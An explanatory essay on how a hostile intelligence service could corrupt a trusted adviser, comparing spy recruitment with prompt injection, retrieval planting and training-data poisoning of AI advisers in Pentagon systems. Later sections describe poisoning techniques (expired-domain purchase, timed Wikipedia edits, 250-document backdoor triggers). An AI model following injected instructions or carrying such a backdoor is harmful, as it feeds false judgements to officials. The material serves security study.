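# Recruiting a spy versus poisoning or injecting an AI adviser

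## What it means to corrupt a trusted adviser

Leaders of states decide largely on what other people tell them. A president or a theatre commander rarely sees the raw intercept or the cargo record; somebody has selected it, interpreted it and written it up. A hostile intelligence service that wants to change a decision can therefore interfere with how evidence reaches the leader, and the best target is a source the leader already trusts. For most of history that source has been a person. A recruited source is somebody with access or influence who secretly works for a foreign service. In the 2020s AI advisers became another possible target. An AI adviser is a language-model system (software that generates text, like a chatbot) whose summaries, assessments or recommendations officials use in making decisions. With either one, the service is trying to make the rival's leaders believe something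 false without their noticing that an outsider was involved.

Steering a rival's judgement takes more than stealing its secrets. A theft succeeds once the thief has a copy of what the rival knows, whatever the rival does next. Influence requires a false belief to reach someone who can act on it while the decision is still open, and that person has to keep believing it despite everything else they hear. One spy can do both, and in principle so can one corrupted computer system, but succeeding at theft is weak evidence that either can influence decisions.

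Most of the espionage that the public knows about is theft. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, probably the two best-known American traitors of the late Cold War, sold Moscow both documents and the names of people who were spying for the United States. Neither man's main task was to influence American policy. The famous case of influence comes from the Second World War, when the British security service MI5 took control of German spies in Britain and used them to send Germany a mixture of true and false reports. Spies who appear to work for one service but are controlled by its opponent are called double agents.

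The spy cases are good evidence of how a service finds, pays and eventually loses a source, but thin evidence of whether he changed a decision. That is partly because influence is hard to establish even with the archives open. Investigators can count stolen documents, but a misled minister might have made the same choice anyway. The cases are probably also a skewed sample, since a leader who never learns that someone misled him leaves no case to study. The AI experiments have a similar gap, because researchers mostly measure whether a model's output changed and seldom whether an official who read it then acted differently.

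### How an AI adviser produces an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) across a vast amount of general text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights each time toward the right prediction. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but only continues whatever text it gets. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers until it follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and refuses some requests. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until a new version comes out, and everyone who uses a version uses the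 same weights.

When an official asks a question, the model works from those weights and the text it receives: standing instructions from whoever set up the system, the question, and any file the official has attached. In many systems, a search program first looks through a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and adds passages that seem to match the question. An analyst reads the model's answer, perhaps edits it, and passes it on, often in a document that carries the authority of the analyst's office.

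An outsider can get in at three points along this path:

1. The training data. In data poisoning, the attacker places material in the model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The planted behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only under a condition the attacker chose, the trigger.
2. The retrieval corpus. Here the attacker leaves the model alone and plants false documents where the adviser's search will find them. The model may then summarise them quite faithfully.
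3. The text the model reads while it answers. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a file, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The weakness exists because instructions and documents reach the model as one run of text, with no dependable mark of which words carry authority.

A single planted web page can carry a false claim, a hidden instruction or both, so retrieval attacks and prompt injection overlap in practice. A false document has to look credible to the model, and ideally to a human who checks the citation, whereas a hidden instruction needs no credibility if the model simply follows it. Spies can also recruit the analyst, as they always have, to alter an uncorrupted answer before passing it up to superiors.

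These points are much more open in some systems than in others. The US Army's Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that helps recruiters with waivers and procedures, draws on a curated knowledge base of approved Army guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An outsider would first have to get a document past whoever approves the guidance. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, was much more open when BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* described it in early 2026. Google's Gemini model there checked its answers against cached Google search results by default to reduce invented facts. Some service members worried that this could compromise the integrity of the data. Their concern was reasonable because anyone can publish a web page, although getting that page into the results for a particular question is harder.

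### Where governments use AI advisers

The Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) cited the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the portal had 1.7 million users by July, along with more than 100,000 custom AI agents, which are software assistants for particular tasks. By late September it had drawn over 2 million users in one week, according to an official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

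User counts are a poor guide to AI's influence on decisions, because much of the work done with it is travel forms, memos and award packages. Some offices go further. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said that staff may not bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once. Another official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox, and that four hours of work on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a commercial model.

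The Maven Smart System is closer to the decisions. This platform, from the software company Palantir, merges intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and other feeds for commanders and analysts, and includes a language model. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October then opened it to every Marine Corps command; officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. No staff can read that much, so the officers who rely on it must work from selections and summaries. NATO also acquired Maven, in March 2025, according to *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (Il Foglio, 2026).

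US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, has used AI advisers in the strict sense. During the Iran war, its data scientists built a tool inside Maven that picked out and summarised State Department cables likely to affect the command's work, such as those on access to bases and overflight. Another tool summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had previously occupied four or five people for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes all this from one official's interview with another outlet, DefenseScoop, which did not report any independent check of the time savings. If the cables tool omits or distorts a cable in its summary, the commander may have no reason to open the original.

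The language model that does this work inside Maven has changed, and reports conflict about when. In March 2026 it was Anthropic's Claude, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The Pentagon had by then fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use and had ordered a phase-out. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude around the end of September. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports their account and the department's statement of 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A few days later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed the replacement.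 According to his remarks, summarised in Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026), the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and users who build applications choose among them.

The dispute is about the date of the change, and by mid-October the officials' accounts agree that Claude is out. The change itself matters more to an attacker. A hostile service that had spent years on a backdoor in one company's model would have lost its position within months, for reasons unrelated to counterintelligence. A false story on the public web would still have been useful after the switch, because any of the new models might train on it or retrieve it.

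A person who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven told the BBC that officials frequently used the technology when compiling one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

American systems dominate the public record, in part because American officials discuss them at conferences. China's armed forces are also interested. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, draws on Chinese military media, patent applications and procurement records to assess how the People's Liberation Army views and applies generative AI in intelligence work. It also raises the possibility that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to make open sources less useful to foreign analysts, which would be an attack on what an adviser retrieves.

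### The Chinese ship report

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that the story rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved answered CNN's request for comment.

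According to a retelling in the Indian Express, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot in the spring, during the war with Iran, about intelligence on the ship's manifest that the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii had supplied. The material combined classified signals intelligence with open sources. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that the report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

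CNN's sources described an error. None suggested an attack, and nothing in the coverage points to foreign involvement, so the episode is not evidence that poisoning or prompt injection works against a real command. It is, however, a rare account of what happens after a model produces a false judgement. An analyst failed to catch the error, and the judgement reached readers in a format they trusted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* stresses that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Even if they had doubts about chatbots in general, they had no obvious reason to apply them to this report.

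Some of CNN's sources thought the conditions for such errors were common. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story, reports that older intelligence officials complained of pressure to produce reports faster and said younger analysts trust the tools more readily. It also cites a former senior official as saying that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with superficial changes. If that is right, the internal tools inherit whatever is in the commercial models' training data. According to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

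CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The retellings also differ on whether the analyst typed in the classified material or the chatbot drew it from government holdings, which would affect where an attacker could have got in.

A deliberate deception would also have been harder to produce than this accidental error. The error could have concerned any ship on any day, but a hostile service would need to put a particular false claim in front of particular people at a useful moment. Officials caught this mistake by going back to the underlying information, but a service that had also planted documents to match the false claim might have got past that check. This is conjecture, but it is the reason to treat a deliberate deception as more than a hallucination that someone caused on purpose.

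### Six points of comparison

A recruited analyst could have shown the same commanders the same false sentence about the cargo. Six things determine whether a hostile service would do better with the analyst or the chatbot, and a defender has to consider the same six.

- Cost: the money, time and skilled people that the attempt takes, and what the service loses if it fails. A failed approach to an official can end in an arrest, while a failed web page may cost next to nothing.
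- Reach: how many officials and decisions the false judgement gets to. An analyst writes for a limited readership, whereas one version of a model may serve a whole department.
- Control: whether the service can choose the false belief, time it, revise it and call it off. A spy has a handler, the intelligence officer who directs, pays and checks him. A poisoned model has nobody in that role once training ends.
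- Detection: how the victim might discover the corruption, how long that takes, and whether an honest mistake would look the same.
- Attribution: whether the victim can work out who was responsible, with enough confidence to act on it.
- Damage: what the victim has to reconstruct afterwards, including which reports were false and which decisions rested on them. In the ship case that meant one report and one operation. A model that had been giving corrupted answers for a year would leave investigators with a much longer list, if anyone had kept the answers.

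## How a human source is recruited or turned

A hostile intelligence service can persuade somebody in the rival government to work for it in secret, or it can take control of somebody whose reports the rival already reads and believes. Former intelligence officers have described recruitment in some detail. Much of the best evidence about turned sources comes from Britain's wartime files.

### The recruitment cycle

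Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides the work into six steps. The CIA uses almost the same verbs in its public job notice for case officers, its term for handlers.

1. Spotting. The officer looks for people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want to know. If the aim is to influence decisions, the best candidate may be somebody who drafts or briefs, even if others see more secrets.
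2. Assessing. The officer checks whether the person really has the access that his job suggests, and starts to work out his motives, his weaknesses and whether he is suited to a double life.
3. Developing. The officer builds a relationship, often by doing small favours such as help with a visa, and sees how the person responds to a first request for something that is not public. An internal telephone directory is the classic choice.
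4. Pitching. The officer asks the person to work for the service. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its recruiters to proceed by half-suggestions, to let the first concrete proposal come from the other person and to leave themselves a way out if he refused.
5. Handling. The new source learns how to meet and communicate safely, receives tasks and reports back. He also has to go on doing his ordinary job well enough to keep his access.
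6. Ending. The officer passes the source to a colleague or breaks off contact.

A walk-in, someone who volunteers to spy, skips most of the first four steps, so the service has to assess him afterwards, including whether the rival sent him. Slow development builds loyalty, as the former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, but the loyalty is often to the recruiting officer. One source told Polymeropoulos that he was really spying for him, not for the American government. Recruiting officers usually move on to other posts, and the source may then have second thoughts.

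The relationship needs constant upkeep even when the handler stays the same. Wippl, who spent 30 years in the CIA, quotes the view that a good case officer "re-recruits the agent every meeting" while watching for changes in behaviour that could reveal a problem.

Recruiters can also make a target more receptive. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Wilder (2017) attributes most self-interested spying to a combination of a troubled personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. A recruiter who notices the crisis may make it worse, which Wilder calls "ripening" the person's vulnerability. Her evidence comes from case studies of arrested or imprisoned spies, including interviews with more than 40 of them for a US government project called Slammer. As she points out, it cannot include spies who were never caught.

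It also gives a recruiter little help in choosing among candidates. About 1.2 million Americans held active top-secret clearances in 2015, whereas the authorities arrested only 20 spies in 1984 and 1985 combined, the peak years of the 1980s. Many people with debts, grudges or failing marriages never consider treason. Wilder makes this point to explain why security officers cannot predict who will spy, but a recruiter has the same problem. If he guesses wrong, his target may report him.

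### Why people agree to spy

Officers traditionally sort motives under the mnemonic MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Money includes whatever it can buy, such as a child's education or a way out of a bad situation. Ideology covers people who believe in the other side's cause or have come to hate their own government's. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s with only a promise that they would look after him if he moved to the West. Compromise means blackmail, or a mistake that leaves someone thinking he needs a foreign service's help to avoid punishment. Ego covers the wish to feel important and often a wish for revenge, as with an officer who thinks he deserved a promotion someone else got.

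According to Burkett, CIA training discourages blackmail because people forced into spying are resentful, do just enough to escape punishment and have plenty of chances to betray their handler. These problems matter even more when a service wants influence. A blackmailed clerk can still photograph a document, but it is hard to force an adviser to argue well in a meeting his handler cannot attend.

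Burkett thinks the MICE scheme is no longer useful. It may explain why somebody starts spying, but not why he keeps going for decades under great strain, or how a handler could get better work from him. It was also built around Cold War officials, whereas recruiters now often approach people outside governments who have competing loyalties to family, tribe, religion and nation. And it encourages officers to look for weaknesses and use money to control sources, so a source who acted from conviction starts to feel like hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer who often saw American colleagues cut off a source's funds to discipline him. Felix thought this often produced unreliable information in espionage and could be fatal in a political operation.

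The four motives are also hard to separate. Petkus, another writer on recruitment, notes that many spies take money although their main motive is anger at a system that hurt their pride.

Aldrich Ames's case shows what Burkett thinks MICE leaves out. In 1985 Ames, who was close to bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington. He intended to sell information just once, for $50,000, about people he suspected were double agents. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him, then told him that the KGB's one concern was his safety and that to protect him it had to know which sources inside the KGB could tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union. Money explains the first sale, but Cherkashin got the list by persuading Ames that they were now partners in keeping him safe. This account comes from Cherkashin's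 memoir, so he may have exaggerated his skill.

Burkett's alternative is RASCLS, after six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in the 1980s:

- Reciprocation: people feel bound to return a favour. A concession has the same effect, so a recruiter can ask for something large, retreat, and get the smaller thing he wanted.
- Authority: people comply more readily with somebody who seems to have a powerful organisation behind him. The OSS gave its recruiters the same advice.
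- Scarcity: an offer looks more valuable when it may soon disappear. A handler might mention superiors who will end the relationship unless they see results.
- Commitment and consistency: people like to act in line with what they have already said or done. A target who agrees that two countries need informal channels may later hand over the telephone directory, and then something secret.
- Liking: people are drawn to those who resemble them or praise them. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s, took its money, but his handler also reminded him strongly of his older brother.
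- Social proof: people look to others to decide what is normal. A handler can tell a nervous source how earlier sources brought documents out safely.

Support for the fourth principle comes from the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators got American airmen to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, and then to write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to germ warfare that had not happened, and for a time believed they were guilty.

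RASCLS is a better guide than MICE to what a recruiter should do at each meeting, but MICE is more useful for deciding whom to approach, so the two schemes compete less than Burkett suggests. Burkett argues that RASCLS rests on decades of experiments in social psychology, but the example he takes from Cialdini is a Boy Scout selling chocolate bars, which involves none of the risks of treason. His evidence about spies comes from rereading famous cases whose outcomes he already knew, and he does not compare recruiters trained in one scheme with those trained in the other.

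### How many spies volunteer

Many spies never go through the full recruitment cycle. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre on personnel security, covers 209 Americans, grouped by when they began spying. Its recruitment figures leave out two of them. The percentages below are shares of everyone in the row, and the last column is a subset of the recruited.

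| Began spying | People | Volunteered | Recruited | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 67 | 34 (51%) | 33 (49%) | 26 (39%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 (64%) | 27 (36%) | 15 (20%) |
| 1990–2015 | 66 | 39 (59%) | 27 (41%) | 16 (24%) |

Across all three periods, foreign services recruited 57 of 207 people, a little over a quarter. Friends or relatives brought in the other recruits. For example, John Walker, a US Navy man who spied for Moscow, recruited members of his family when he was about to retire and lose his access.

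Herbig's figures on motive give some support to Burkett's doubts about money. Money was a motive for 45% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28% of those who began after 1990, when divided loyalties came second at 22%.

The study's main limit is that it includes only known cases described in open sources. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier report on the same database, lists what such a collection leaves out: cases that are still classified, spies the government identified but chose not to prosecute, and spies nobody has found.

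The missing cases probably include more recruits than volunteers. A volunteer often begins by telephoning or visiting an embassy that the FBI is watching. In the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, the authorities stopped 39% of offenders before they passed anything. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the Americans recruited by foreign services passed information. A spy chosen and trained by professionals is presumably also harder to find later.

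The ratio has already moved in that direction, from two volunteers for every recruit in the 2002 report to about four for every three in the 2017 study. Old cases that came to light between the two reports may explain part of the change. Wider criteria may also explain part of it, because the later study's most recent group includes leaks to the press, illegal exports and economic espionage. Neither report separately counts spies whose task was to change a decision.

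### Taking over a source the rival already trusts

A service does not need to find a willing official if it can gain control of somebody who already reports to the rival. That person becomes a controlled source, meaning that the controlling service decides what he reports, whether or not the rival knows it. The controlling service sends feed material through him, which is true or false information meant to build trust or to mislead. The rival keeps sending him questions and circulating his answers. Moscow used controlled sources against the CIA after Ames's betrayals, but the best-documented example is British.

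MI5's Double-Cross system began with a Welsh-born electrical engineer, codenamed Snow, whom MI5 had caught spying for Germany. He became the first of 120 wartime German spies MI5 turned into double agents, according to the historian Christopher Andrew in *MI5 in World War II*. A captured spy who refused to cooperate could face execution, which makes this the harshest form of compromise. The CIA's objections to blackmail mattered less here because MI5 could hold the spy and supervise every message he sent.

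From January 1941, the Twenty Committee coordinated the false information. Its name is a pun, since twenty in Roman numerals, XX, is also a double cross. The committee was needed because a careless report from one double agent could contradict another's and expose both. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, later wrote that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

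#### Garbo before Normandy

Masterman thought the greatest of the double agents was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. Most of the others had spied for Germany until MI5 caught them, but The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* explains that Garbo had started deceiving the Germans on his own before MI5 took him on. He sent them reports about places he had never visited. MI5 gained a source who had the Germans' attention and needed no coercion.

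Garbo and his MI5 handler, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 28 sub-agents, most of them supposedly in Britain and others as far away as Ceylon. The sub-agents plausibly explained how he knew about many places at once, and he could blame them for mistakes. *GARBO* (Thames & Hudson, 2026) describes how he gradually earned the trust of German intelligence in this way.

Garbo could not have kept that trust with invented reports alone, because the Germans could check some of them against events. MI5 therefore had to give away true information, and it chose material that would do little harm. The best method was to send accurate information too late for the Germans to use. Before the Allied landings in French North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote a letter containing an accurate warning. It was postmarked before the landings but arrived too late to be useful. The Germans regretted the delay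 and admired the report. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, he tried the same thing with a radio warning that the invasion fleet was at sea. By the time the German operators received it, the troops were landing in Normandy. The warning did the Allies almost no harm, and it showed the Germans that Garbo had known about the invasion beforehand.

The deception came when the Germans trusted Garbo most. They could see the landings for themselves, so he lied about their purpose. In a message quoted by The Local, he called Normandy "a large scale diversionary operation" meant to draw in as many German reserves as possible. The main attack, he reported, would come in the Pas de Calais, further up the coast. This fitted what German commanders could observe, as well as earlier reports from him and other double agents about a large, mostly fictional army waiting in south-east England.

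A deceiver usually has to guess whether the other side believes him, but MI5 had much better information because Britain was reading German codes. Garbo's German handlers passed his reports to Berlin by enciphered radio, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read much of this traffic. MI5 could see whether a report had gone forward, whether its meaning had survived and what the Germans thought of the source. If the Germans had doubts, Harris and Garbo could adjust the next message. Andrew calls the codebreakers' support indispensable.

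Even so, these decrypts mostly showed what German intelligence officers believed. The historian David Kenyon, quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, warns that they do not establish what the high command believed or whether German policy changed. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, was inefficient and did little analysis. Its outstations forwarded almost any scrap to Berlin because a stream of reports helped justify their salaries and expenses. So an enthusiastic comment from Garbo's handler and the Iron Cross that Germany awarded Garbo are both weak evidence about a general's decision.

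Troop movements are better evidence. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 reported to Churchill that the Germans had planned to move certain divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy but, because of a possible threat to Calais, had either recalled them on the way or never moved them. This does show a decision at the right level. MI5 attributed it to the threat, which the Germans had inferred from many sources. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* goes considerably further and credits Garbo's messages with diverting 22 divisions, a number MI5's wording does not give. Garbo was one part of a deception that also used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and other double agents. German commanders were also inclined to expect an attack at the narrowest part of the Channel. Garbo very likely helped to keep those divisions where they were, but nobody can separate out his share.

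### Ana Montes

Garbo's reports had to get past German intelligence officers before they could affect a decision, whereas Ana Montes was herself an intelligence analyst, writing for the government she was betraying. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the US Justice Department. In 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the Pentagon and the armed forces, and she worked there as an analyst until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence. The Pentagon inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) sets out the history, drawing on more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviews with Montes and 78 current and former officials.

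Cuba recruited her before she got the DIA job, so it did not have to corrupt an established analyst. Her DIA career therefore has no honest period that investigators could compare with her later work.

Burkett describes her as a senior analyst who won several awards for "exceptional analytic work" and reached GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Cuba paid her no salary, and she said she had acted from ideology. DoD OIG includes a picture of George Tenet, then the deputy head of American intelligence, giving her a certificate of distinction. It also discusses a possible fellowship for her at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the government's joint estimates. She certainly had the opportunity to slant what officials read about Cuba.

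Claims that she did so, and that it mattered, are allegations. In May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, attacked a 1998 government report that had found Cuba to be no significant military threat. He called it unbalanced, noted that Montes had helped to draft it, and blamed Cuban intelligence in large part for its conclusions. Her part in the drafting is a good reason for suspicion, but other agencies also contributed. Cuba's armed forces had shrunk badly after Soviet aid ended, so an honest analyst could easily have reached the same conclusion. To show that Montes changed the conclusion, an investigator would need her drafts, her colleagues' objections and some sign of what the report would have concluded without her.

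In April 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence ordered a damage assessment, whose terms of reference focused on the classified and sensitive information she had put at risk. The inspector general was asked to examine DIA's security and the intelligence agencies' response. Neither official inquiry was mainly about whether sixteen years of assessments were wrong.

Cuba may also have had good reason not to ask Montes to distort her analysis much. An analyst who keeps reaching conclusions that favor Cuba will eventually attract attention, and Montes was valuable as a source of stolen secrets for as long as her colleagues respected her work. Using a spy for influence as well as theft puts the theft at risk.

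### What recruiters need from a person

All of these operations began with something the source wanted or feared. Ames needed money, Montes believed in a cause, Garbo hated the Nazis, and the captured German spies wanted to live. A language model has no debts, convictions or family, so an attacker cannot use MICE to recruit it.

A handler also can't form the kind of relationship with a model that kept Popov going through years of danger. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) argues that AI could help American officers at every stage of recruitment, but that espionage still depends on empathy and trust between people. In that scheme, the source is still human, and officers use AI to reach him.

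The source usually knows that he is betraying his side. He can lose his nerve, confess to his wife or change sides again, and he can answer questions if the authorities catch him. Officials debriefed Montes between the spring of 2002 and the middle of 2004 and produced more than 40 transcripts. An official may also unknowingly repeat a falsehood from a friend whom he takes for an honest diplomat, but then the friend knows about the deception and can confess to it.

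## Planting behaviour in a model through its training data

An attacker who cannot recruit a model can still influence what it learns. Language models learn mostly from text that strangers put on the public web, and a hostile intelligence service can put text there too. The service must then get that text into a model's training data, and the text must have enough effect in training to change what the model says.

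### From a web page to a model's answers

Developers often begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by an automatic program called a crawler. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, come from Common Crawl. Software extracts the readable text from each page, discards pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or are poorly written, and removes duplicates. The remaining text is used for pretraining, and people could read only a tiny fraction of it beforehand.

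Each prediction in pretraining adjusts the weights only slightly, so a single page barely changes the model. When many pages pair the same two things, such as a company's name and the word "unreliable", the adjustments add up and the model becomes more likely to produce one after the other. If the pages vary enough in wording and setting, the link also appears in sentences that none of the pages contained. This happens whether or not the pages are true. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models that developers keep updating with new text, suggests that repeated misinformation may have an effect on a model similar to the illusory truth effect in psychology, where people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it.

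Attackers can use such associations to build a backdoor, which ties the unwanted behaviour to a trigger, or to make the model give a slanted or false answer to anybody who asks about a subject. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call the second approach belief manipulation. "Belief" here means what the model tends to say.

A backdoor is harder to find than a general shift in behaviour, because the model seems ordinary to a tester who does not know the trigger. But somebody has to get the trigger into the text the model reads, or the attacker has to pick a phrase that officials will type anyway. A general shift needs no trigger, but anyone who tests the model on the right subject can see it, and it affects every user, possibly including the attacker's own officials.

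### Buying domains and timing edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways that an attacker with little money and no inside access could do this.

An attacker can poison some image datasets by buying expired domain names. The maintainers of these datasets usually publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing and distributing the pictures would be expensive and legally awkward. Users then download the pictures from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions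 of pictures. For LAION-400M, the smaller of the two, that is about 40,000 pictures.

The team bought expired domains from ten datasets to see whether people still downloaded these old lists. They returned an error message to every request for a picture and logged the requests, counting more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The model mislabelled the targeted picture 60% of the time.

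The other method applies to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably miss the training data. But Wikipedia does not let crawlers copy the live site, so developers use official snapshots. The software that makes the snapshots works through the articles in a fixed order on announced dates. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. An attacker could make the edit just beforehand, and it would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the site an hour later.

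They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Of the 35 languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimate for the most vulnerable was 25.3%. The team calculated these figures from edit histories without making any edits, and expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below them.

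They also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already used the domain method, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

Six of the ten image datasets have since begun publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The team also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. A strict check would discard many pictures, though. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because site owners had resized or re-saved the others. Three datasets that came out after the paper first circulated had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators had time to correct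 it. They report only that Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

The $60 figure does not apply directly to AI advisers, because it is the price of pictures in a dataset that exists as a list of links, whereas a language model learns mainly from stored text. The Wikipedia method is more relevant to language models, but it may reach less of their training data than it used to. Zhang and colleagues calculated that it could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset. Developers often repeat Wikipedia text in training, so the document count understates its weight, but the difference is large.

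### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

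The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, because larger models normally get more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

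The planted behaviour was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test the models, the team gave them 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger increased the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

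The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on its standard amount of text. The effect was about the same in both, although the share was more than twenty times as large in the smallest model.

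Whether an attack on a large model is realistic depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, the share that Zhang and colleagues had mostly used, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the size in this experiment. Each larger model would need more. If 250 documents are enough whatever the model's size, a developer cannot prevent the attack by adding clean text. Collecting more of the web even helps the attacker, because it covers more places where somebody could have left a poisoned document.

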